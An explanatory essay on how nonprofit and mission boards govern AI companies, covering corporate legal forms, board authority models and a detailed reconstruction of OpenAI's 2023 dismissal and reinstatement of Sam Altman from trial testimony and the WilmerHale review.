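# How well nonprofit and mission-driven boards oversee companies that depend on staff, compute and investors

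## What a mission board is, and what it can and cannot decide

A mission board is a board of directors or trustees whose legal or chartered duty is to a public purpose, alone or alongside profit. Universities, hospitals and charities have long had such boards, and some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have them too. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, a rival, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the directors. These arrangements are meant to leave someone other than the shareholders in charge when safety and profit conflict.

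Mission boards are usually small, and their members work part-time. The AI companies they oversee need scarce researchers, a great deal of computing power and repeated rounds of outside money. Researchers, compute suppliers and investors can all refuse to provide these, so a board can have every legal power it needs and still be unable to use them.

Marram, an invented company used here as an example, trains AI models that design medicines. It has 150 employees, about 20 of whom know how to train its largest model. It rents its computing power from a single cloud company, has enough cash for nine months, and was worth $2 billion when it last sold shares. A charity, the Marram Foundation, holds the shares that elect Marram's directors. The Foundation's purpose is to make safe medicines widely available. Its seven directors, none of whom works at Marram, also make up the company's board.

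### The board's levers

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board. In practice, the board appoints a chief executive to run the company and keeps a few decisions for itself.

Dismissing the chief executive is the best known of these, and it is legally quick. Unless a company's own rules require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. At Marram, four of the seven directors make a quorum, and three of those four can dismiss the chief executive. They can do so on a video call, after giving whatever notice the bylaws require.

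The board must also approve any merger, or any sale of substantially all the company's assets, before it goes to the stockholders, and it cannot delegate that decision to a committee. This is mainly a power to block deals, because Marram's directors can stop a sale on their own but need a buyer to complete one.

A further lever is the power to demand information from management, which matters more than it first appears to.

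A mission body that also owns shares can choose the directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director with or without cause, although they usually need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. A company can also create a special class of shares whose holders elect some or all of the directors, and only those holders vote on removing those directors without cause. Control of the board can therefore be separate from ownership of the profits. The Marram Foundation could own 5 per cent of Marram's value and still pick every director, much as Anthropic's trustees elect directors through shares that carry almost no claim on profit.

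### Three legal forms and who can enforce them

Marram combines a charity with a company. The charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose. The charity has no shareholders to complain if they breach those duties, so that job falls to the state attorney general. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

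OpenAI's restructuring is an example of how that power works. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. Fortune (2025) reported that former OpenAI employees and charities petitioned both officials to block the plan. Jennings issued a statement of no objection a year after opening the review, once OpenAI had accepted conditions that included giving her advance notice of significant governance changes.

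The petitioners could only ask the attorneys general to act, and the attorneys general decided whether to do so. A restructuring suits this kind of review because it is public and takes months, which gives an official time to hire experts and bargain. An attorney general has far less chance of reviewing a decision to release a product next week, and may never hear of it.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation (its founding document). Delaware's PBC law took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's open legal casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the certificate. The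 statute does not rank these three interests.

That balance is hard to enforce. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over it. At Marram, if it were a PBC, that would mean shares worth $40 million. If Marram were also listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth would be enough. A patient whom Marram's medicines were supposed to help could not sue, because directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit. Even when stockholders can sue, the test is lenient towards directors. Their balancing decision stands if they were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A PBC must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its own rules require publication.

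The PBC form lets directors favour the mission and protects them when they do, but it does little to compel them. A mission body that elects the directors, or owns more than 2 per cent of the shares, adds some of the missing pressure.

Shareholders can also vote to give up a company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) contained a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. The current version has replaced that section with a rule that bars nonprofits without stock from merging with a PBC, and it sets no special vote for giving up PBC status. The ordinary procedure for amending a certificate therefore applies, which normally requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding stock. A mission body can refuse the resolution only if it controls the board.

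Nevada's law looks stricter. Under *Benefit Corporations* in the Nevada Revised Statutes, a company can drop its benefit corporation status only if two-thirds of every class of shares agrees, including classes that otherwise have no vote. Directors must publish a yearly report, and a single director can start proceedings against the company for neglecting its purpose but cannot seek money damages.

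Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was formed on 9 March 2023, according to its entry in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal. It took the form of a benefit corporation, with the aim of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. That wording follows Nevada's definition of a general public benefit. The law requires the company to measure itself against an outside standard, but nobody outside has to audit or certify the result. The Decoder overstated this requirement when it said that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance every year.

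xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relayed a CNBC report on the state filings. Few people outside the company seem to have noticed, and a year later Fortune was still listing xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. The two-thirds rule protects a minority of shareholders who care about the mission, but it offers no protection when the shareholders agree to give up the status.

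A purpose trust exists to pursue an aim, which under Delaware law need not be charitable. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can take them to court. A purpose trust has no such people, so someone else must hold the trustees to its aim. The trust's terms can name this person, called an enforcer, and if they do not, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint one. By default, a member of the public with no particular interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to do so. The Delaware Code treats enforcers as fiduciaries, meaning they must act for the trust's ends and not their own.

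The people who draft a purpose trust therefore largely decide who can enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* who can enforce that one: the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. An attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, but that role does not automatically extend to a trust whose purpose is not charitable.

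### What directors owe and what they know

A company's directors owe it duties of care and loyalty, whatever its legal form. Care means learning the material facts reasonably available before deciding. Loyalty means putting the company's interests, or a charity's purpose, ahead of one's own. If Marram's chief executive owned a laboratory that Marram wanted to buy, the Delaware Code would protect the purchase from challenge if the directors without a stake in it knew the material facts and approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by disinterested stockholders, or proof that the deal was fair, would also protect it.

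Delaware's courts treat oversight as part of directors' duty of loyalty. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must respond to the warnings it produces. Even a weak reporting system usually meets this standard if the directors made an honest attempt.

To carry out these duties, directors may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. This right is broad, but a director has to know what to look for. Marram's directors meet for six days a year, and management proposes the agenda, writes the papers and picks the test results that go into them. A director who asks for the safety tests on a new model receives the tests that the staff ran and wrote up, and has little way to tell which tests they never ran.

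The Delaware Code allows for this dependence by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. Few people would take a part-time seat without that rule, since no director could check everything personally. But the rule also removes much of the legal pressure to check.

### Formal and real authority

A board can hold the right to decide while someone else effectively controls the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the first formal authority and the second real authority, and use a board and its management as one of their examples.

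In their model, a superior (here the board) and a subordinate (here management) choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The board has probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and management has probability *e*. Each can raise its probability by putting in more time and effort. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If only management is informed, it proposes its own favourite and the board approves it, because a board that chose blindly could easily do worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

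Let *B* be the value to the board of its preferred project, and α the share of that value which the board can expect from management's favourite. The board's expected payoff is then:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − the cost of the board's own investigation

The middle term covers the cases in which real authority passes to management. Suppose Marram's board is informed 20 per cent of the time and management 90 per cent, and the two sides prefer the same project in 70 per cent of cases. The board then makes the choice in 20 per cent of cases, and management makes it in 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), with the board's approval. The board still gets its preferred project about 70 per cent of the time, mostly because management wanted it too. In roughly 22 per cent of cases the board approves a project that it would have rejected had it known more, and it could go for years without noticing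 that management makes most of the choices.

In the model, management puts less work into finding projects if it expects the board to overrule it, so more supervision can leave the board worse off. Suppose Marram's directors double their own chance of being informed to 40 per cent, and management's falls from 90 to 70 per cent in response. The board now gets its preferred project about 69 per cent of the time, slightly less than before.

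Management may also withhold information from the board. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate shares what it knows only if it gains more from a well-informed superior than from getting its own way. On Marram's figures, management gains more from getting its own way. The board's favourite project gives management 70 per cent of what it wants, whereas if the board is uninformed, management has a 90 per cent chance of being informed and so able to get everything it wants. A board with the right to overrule management can therefore end up knowing less than one that can only advise.

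Three other conditions, all familiar to part-time directors, shift real authority to subordinates. An overloaded superior investigates each matter less. Urgency has the same effect, because checking delays the project. When several superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others, although having more checkers can offset this.

The basic model fits a safety mission imperfectly, since it assumes that management's favourite project always does the board some good. A board that worries about a dangerous product faces projects that do harm. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if management can prove what it knows, an uninformed board can withhold approval until it has seen evidence that rules out the harmful project. Marram's directors can therefore insist on test results before a model's release without understanding the model in detail, provided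 that they can verify the results and the company can withstand the delay.

The paper also describes a superior who lets the subordinate act without permission and can step in afterwards, but only at a large loss. The superior intervenes only when they expect a greater loss from leaving things alone. Dismissing a chief executive is this kind of intervention, and for an AI company the size of the resulting loss depends on what other people do next.

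### Staff, compute and capital

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the subordinate has no reason to quit because the superior's choices never leave him worse off than if nothing happened. They note that quitting becomes relevant once the superior's preferred project can hurt him badly, which is often the case that matters for mission boards. Real authority in such a company requires enough knowledge to make a decision and the ability to make it hold despite what others can do in response.

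What staff, compute suppliers and investors can do depends on their outside options, meaning what they would get by walking away from the company. A veto is a right to block a decision while staying. Anyone who supplies something the company cannot replace in time has close to a veto, even if no contract grants one.

Staff constrain the board first, because they can leave within days. Suppose an engineer at Marram expects $2 million in pay over the next four years and holds shares worth $3 million. Staying is worth $5 million, so she turns down a rival's package worth $4 million. The board then dismisses the chief executive, investors postpone the next funding round, and her shares lose half their value. Staying is now worth $3.5 million, less than the rival's offer. She may leave even if she agrees with the board about safety. Each departure among the 20 key researchers also makes the company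 worth less to those who remain, so one departure can lead to others.

Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud capacity needed to train and run AI models. Marram's supplier can decline to renew the contract or to provide more capacity for the next model, and moving to another supplier could take months. The supplier's outside option is to rent the same chips to another customer, which costs it little when demand is high. It can also offer Marram's researchers jobs and the chips they need to continue their work, which improves the researchers' outside option as well as its own.

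Capital is the third dependency. Marram has nine months of cash, and its investors can decline to invest more or can back a competitor instead. Some will also hold a veto in the strict sense. The Delaware Code lets a company make contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite the board's general power to manage, and investors use such contracts to require their consent to steps such as issuing new shares or selling the company.

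The need for capital can affect a company's legal form. OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to appeal more to investors and was a key step in its bid for billions more in funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", as Fortune reported. On that view, investors put up with nonprofit control, and a board that uses its control makes it harder for the company to raise money.

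Even so, not every threat is credible. The engineer loses her unvested shares if she leaves. Investors who refuse to fund Marram may wipe out their existing investment, and so may a cloud company that cuts off a customer it partly owns. A board is in a much stronger position if it has two years of cash, a second compute supplier and a replacement chief executive whom the researchers respect. Its position is weak when a single firm can offer the staff jobs, compute and money, as OpenAI's directors found after they dismissed Altman in November 2023.

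The dependencies also affect some decisions more than others. If Marram's board replaces the chief executive, it needs the researchers to stay, the supplier to keep supplying and the investors to keep paying, all within a few days of the announcement. The board needs much less from any of them to hold back a model for a month while staff run further tests, but Marram would run out of cash if the board held it back for nine months.

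## OpenAI in 2023: what the directors knew and how they acted on it

At the start of November 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders announced that they had dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after hundreds of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

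### The board and the company beneath it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and noted that the independent directors held no equity.

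The subsidiary relied heavily on Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that his company had invested $13 billion in three deals, $10 billion of it in 2023, and had built supercomputers for OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft received in return a licence to OpenAI's technology, a share of its profits and a say in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its work. The directors had formal authority to dismiss Altman without consulting Microsoft, but they could not easily replace Microsoft's money and computing power.

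LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, all left the board during 2023, and the remaining directors had not filled their seats. This reduced the board from nine directors to six and a majority of the full board from five to four, so the three outsiders needed only one of the three employees to join them.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departure of several directors made a vote against Altman possible. Sutskever said they had left for different reasons, which he could no longer remember. The next few appointments could have made such a vote impossible again, which may help to explain why the directors hurried.

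### The evidence against Altman

Most of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024. He claimed that its leaders had shifted to making money without his knowledge (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever, Zilis, McCauley, Toner and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, gave evidence at the trial in 2026, several by recorded video.

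These witnesses were under oath, but few of them were neutral. Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. Zilis works for Neuralink and is the mother of four of Musk's children. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI, although Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers.

Their evidence is of three kinds. Some is documented in written records from the time. Some is first-hand, from witnesses who saw or heard what they describe. The rest is hearsay, in which a witness passes on what someone else told them.

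The complaint that the board wasn't told in advance about ChatGPT comes from two people who were directors at the time. Toner testified that the directors learned of its launch in November 2022 from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Zilis said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The episode is less convincing as a reason for dismissing Altman a year later. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, which a chief executive might think too minor to need the board's attention, and the directors who objected left Altman in his job.

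Toner gave another example in a 2024 interview. Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name, and she said he never told the board this while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner knows first-hand what Altman told the board, and records can show who owned the fund. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised a similar omission at the trial, pointing out that Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest.

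A more serious allegation concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need pre-release review by OpenAI's internal deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who then ran the legal department, and his account differed from Altman's, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which relayed The Verge's report of her testimony. She also called the difference a "misalignment" between the two men, a milder word that allows for a misunderstanding.

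Murati's testimony on this point is first-hand, because Altman and Kwon both spoke to her. Sutskever's is hearsay, because he described the episode to the outside directors in a memo with screenshots from Murati and never spoke to Kwon. In his deposition he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had thought he knew Altman's position. The safety board's records or a conversation with Kwon could have settled much of this.

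### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever wrote the 52-page memo after he told the outside directors about his concerns and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He also sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not received when they questioned Sutskever in 2025.

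Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman and her written review of Altman. Nobody at the deposition suggested that they were fake. But Murati chose what to pass on and could have left out relevant material, and Sutskever did not look for more.

Sutskever had no documents to support much of what he wrote in the memo. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him this too, and he did not ask Brockman about it. Murati was also the source of the claim that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei, a former colleague who went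 on to co-found Anthropic.

Some of the directors' information was first-hand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he regarded as lying. Another complaint was that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected demands from Dario Amodei, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. That is a criticism of Altman's management, and the board could have agreed with it without concluding that he was dishonest.

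Sutskever named several people whom the directors might want to interview, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up on this suggestion, and he did not remember discussing it with the other directors. He himself had not approached the people named in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. By 2025 he had come to see second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

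The board acted on more than the memo. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially added to worries the directors already had (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She saw Altman's dealings with the board first-hand, but her account of a "toxic culture" in which staff copied his dishonesty repeated what the board had heard.

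Murati had also put her criticisms to Altman directly. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which Field quotes at length, she told him that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and asked him to raise his concerns with her and not with others. The document shows that she was unhappy with him more than a year before the dismissal, but not that he lied to the board. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

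The outside directors could therefore vouch for the complaints about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund from their own knowledge. They relied on Murati for the allegation about safety review and for most of what they knew about events inside the company. They had spoken to her directly as well as reading the memo, which was better than relying on Sutskever alone, but the memo's information also came from her.

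### Altman's answers and Toner's position

Altman has denied the accusations in general terms. When Molo reminded him at the trial that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled people, he said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a former director who had voted to dismiss him had accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying". Altman denied this and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. These broad denials do little to settle whether he misreported what Kwon had told him, or why he did not tell the board about ChatGPT.

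The strongest reason to doubt the directors' judgment is that one director's own seat was in question shortly before the board dismissed Altman. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Weeks later Toner and Sutskever both voted for Altman's dismissal.

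This gave Toner a personal interest in the outcome, although that does not make her testimony false. It also put the majority at risk, because the six directors would have split three to three if an ally of Altman had taken her seat.

### Why the directors kept the process secret

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. The board announced the decision the next day. It said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples.

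Fear of interference is the best-supported explanation for the secrecy before the vote. Sutskever sent his memo only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Altman had authority over the staff the directors would have needed to question, and advance warning would have given him time to lobby other people.

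The directors also had sources to protect. Murati reported to Altman, and one section of the memo accused him of "subtle retaliation" for her earlier feedback. Few people could have supplied those screenshots, so a detailed accusation would have pointed to her even if it didn't name her.

It is harder to establish that the directors said little because of legal exposure. Accusing someone of lying invites a defamation claim, and much of the memo would have been difficult to prove in court. The directors also came under legal pressure after the dismissal. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's statement that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. Legal exposure would be an understandable reason to say as little as possible, but none of the directors gave it in the trial testimony described here.

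These motives explain the secrecy before the announcement much better than the silence after it, because the directors no longer had to keep the plan from Altman once he knew he had lost his job. They said in another statement that Sunday that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no examples. By then people were speculating about the reason, and one theory was that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Toner did not publicly reject that theory in any detail until the following May, when she blamed a pattern of dishonesty, as Fortune (2024) reported.

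Two people whose support the board badly needed complained about the lack of an explanation. Murati testified that Altman had created distrust and at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Nadella, whose company had the most money at stake, said he could get no specifics.

Nadella's complaint is easier to accept than Murati's, because Murati had supplied much of the evidence herself. That weekend she also texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you", according to messages Field published. She seems to have had no justification she was willing to give the staff, and she told the board that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision.

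Toner answered that only Murati could do that, by telling her colleagues that her own concerns had contributed to the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, without realising that "she was the wind". That may be a fair criticism of Murati, but the board can be criticised too, because the directors had announced their "utmost confidence" in her as interim chief executive without first finding out whether she would defend the decision that put her there.

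### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned, a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, commissioned an outside investigation. A special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

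Several of the findings favoured the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had believed dismissing Altman would ease the company's internal management problems. Taylor went further, according to O'Brien and Hadero, and told reporters that the review had found the directors acted in good faith, though the words "good faith" do not appear in the published summary.

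WilmerHale's findings on process were much less favourable. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had also failed to foresee that dismissing him would destabilise the company. These findings are hard to reconcile with the board's description of its process as a "deliberative review". They are supported by Sutskever's deposition, in which he said he thought the process had been rushed because the board was "inexperienced", and that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal.

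WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board was not obliged to dismiss him. This does not establish that he had done nothing seriously wrong, or that the directors lacked good reasons to replace him.

The finding on safety also needs careful interpretation. According to the summary, the directors did not dismiss Altman because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because it was developing them too fast. Nor were they worried about the company's finances or about what it had told its customers, partners and investors. Yet Murati's most serious allegation was about safety review, and Sutskever's memo included the accusation that Altman had created an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The deployment of GPT-4 in India was another red flag for the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting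 OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

These accounts are consistent if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but doubted they would hear the truth if one were. That doubt was itself a safety concern for a board whose job was to oversee safety. WilmerHale's list also leaves out statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

OpenAI published only the summary. OODA Loop (2024) described a report that the company chose not to release, while Tech Brew, relaying an article in The New Yorker, said the investigation never produced a written report. In either case, the public cannot see what caused the "breakdown in trust" that Fortune (2024) reported, which of Sutskever's claims the lawyers tested, or whether they believed Altman or Murati about the safety review.

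The new directors also had an interest in the result. They had taken over as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary who served with Taylor on the committee, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation. The review is good evidence about how the old board acted but much weaker evidence about whether Altman had been honest, because its published findings do not address that question directly.

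### What else the board could have done

An outside investigation before the vote would have addressed the memo's main weakness. Lawyers could have interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and McGrew, read the safety board's records and put the allegations to Altman. WilmerHale took three months to do this work, with the company's cooperation. Altman would almost certainly have learned of an investigation of that length in the autumn of 2023, and he could have pressed for new directors or for Toner's departure while it went on. The investigation would also have exposed Murati while she still worked for him.

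The directors could have taken a smaller step by using their right to inspect the company's records to ask for the GPT-4 Turbo review file. The request would have looked routine from a board with a safety mission. A week of discreet checking would have carried some risk of a leak, particularly once anyone approached Kwon, but the board would have learned whether its most serious allegation was true.

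The board could have suspended Altman on full pay instead of firing him, named an interim chief executive and announced an outside review with a date for its findings. It would have needed to show only that the allegations deserved investigation, not that he had lied. Employees and investors would have had a reason to wait for the result before leaving or withdrawing money, and the board could have reversed the suspension without admitting that it had been wrong.

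If the board had suspended Altman instead of dismissing him, he might still have resigned and taken people with him, and he would have been free to campaign for his return. Weeks without a permanent leader would also have unsettled the staff. But dismissing him caused most of these problems anyway, so a suspension looks like the better choice unless the directors were sure that no investigation could change their minds.

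A fuller statement would have done the board less harm than it seems to have feared, provided it kept to what the directors knew first-hand. They could have described the ChatGPT launch and the Startup Fund without exposing Murati or repeating rumours about Y Combinator. But this would probably not have persuaded anyone. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and many employees might not have cared that the board had heard about the launch late. The board needed Murati to prove the allegations that could have changed their minds.

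Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* argued that the directors' silence doomed them. That is plausible if they had something convincing to disclose. Unless the directors had done more checking beforehand, a longer statement might have given Altman's supporters more to attack.

The directors could also have briefed a few people, including Nadella, before the announcement. He testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its own shareholders and that he wanted to protect its investment, so if told in advance he might well have warned Altman or tried to stop the vote. But a call an hour before the announcement, with two or three specific reasons for firing Altman, would have given him little time to interfere and might have made him slower to take Altman's side.

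Murati's case was different because she already knew most of the evidence. The directors could have made her appointment conditional on her agreeing to tell the staff what she had told the board, which would have had fewer drawbacks than any other step open to them. If she had refused, they would have learned before the vote that their main witness would not support them in public, and they could have delayed it or looked for another interim chief executive.

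### How much proof a board needs

Directors can legally dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, and WilmerHale accepted that OpenAI's board had acted within its discretion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. He also said that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely claims that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. As Piedmont Exedra noted, both opinions assumed that Musk's side could prove its facts. They therefore do not help a board decide what to do when it lacks proof.

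There is a good argument for acting on less than full proof. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, so a chief executive who misleads them also controls much of the evidence of it. A board that waited for documents would be most lenient towards the people who hid things best. Once directors seriously doubt what the chief executive tells them, they can no longer rely on his reports to oversee the company, even if they can't prove a specific lie.

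The opposing argument is that any board can claim to have lost trust. Directors may do so because of a personal quarrel, or because ambitious executives have given them a one-sided account. Both errors were possible in 2023, since Toner had a dispute with Altman and the board relied on Murati. Asking the accused person to respond is an easy way to guard against such errors, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not given Altman that opportunity.

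The right amount of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the chief executive is seriously misleading the board, *K* the cost of keeping someone who is, and *D* the cost of dismissing someone who is not. A board that wants to minimise the expected harm should dismiss when:

*p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose the directors of Marram, the fictional medicines company, put *p* at 60 per cent, *K* at 10 and *D* at 5, with *K* and *D* in any unit of harm to the mission. The expected harm is 6 (0.6 × 10) if they keep the chief executive and 2 (0.4 × 5) if they dismiss her. With these values of *K* and *D*, they should dismiss her whenever *p* is above one third, which is well short of proof.

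That calculation assumes that the dismissal lasts. If staff and investors force the board to take her back, Marram may be worse off than if the directors had done nothing, because she returns with a board that owes its seats to her supporters. Suppose the harm from a failed dismissal is 15 if she has been misleading them and 5 if she has not. The expected harm is then 11 (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5), compared with 6 for leaving her in place. The directors should therefore dismiss her only if they think the dismissal has more than a 56 per cent chance of lasting, however sure they are of their legal powers.

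Further checking can therefore be worthwhile even when it does not change the directors' minds. Marram's directors might still put *p* at 60 per cent after a week of interviews. But if they come away with a record they can show to senior researchers and the main investor, and an interim chief executive who will defend it, the chance that the dismissal lasts might rise from 40 to 80 per cent. The expected loss from dismissing her would then fall from 7.4 to 3.8, which would make the dismissal a sensible decision instead of a mistake.

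OpenAI's directors probably had enough evidence to justify their own loss of trust in Sam Altman. Two of them have described under oath how he dealt with the board, and both the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief technology officer had told them that he was deceptive. They had far less evidence that they could show to anyone else. Sutskever expected that the staff would not much mind Altman's removal, which suggests that the board did not think it would need such evidence.

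## OpenAI in 2023: how staff, Microsoft and investors reversed the dismissal

The dismissal on 17 November 2023 left OpenAI's board with only the four directors who had voted for it. Confino (2023), *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that the company's investors had no right to remove them. The four directors therefore kept their formal authority until they agreed to a settlement on 21 November. They gave way because of what the staff, Microsoft and the investors could do to the company in the meantime.

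Much of the detail about those five days comes from court exhibits examined by GeekWire, a technology news site. The exhibits, which Musk's lawyers selected to support his case, show much more of Microsoft's side than the directors'.

### Friday and Saturday

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would take over the next day. On Friday she phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman of his dismissal at noon Pacific time. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". By that night Brockman had resigned, along with Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

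Microsoft's first public response was calm. Nadella said on Friday that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and "full access to everything we need", and that it remained committed to Murati and her team (Microsoft, 2023). He was mainly reassuring customers, but the directors could also have concluded from this that Microsoft expected to cope if OpenAI collapsed.

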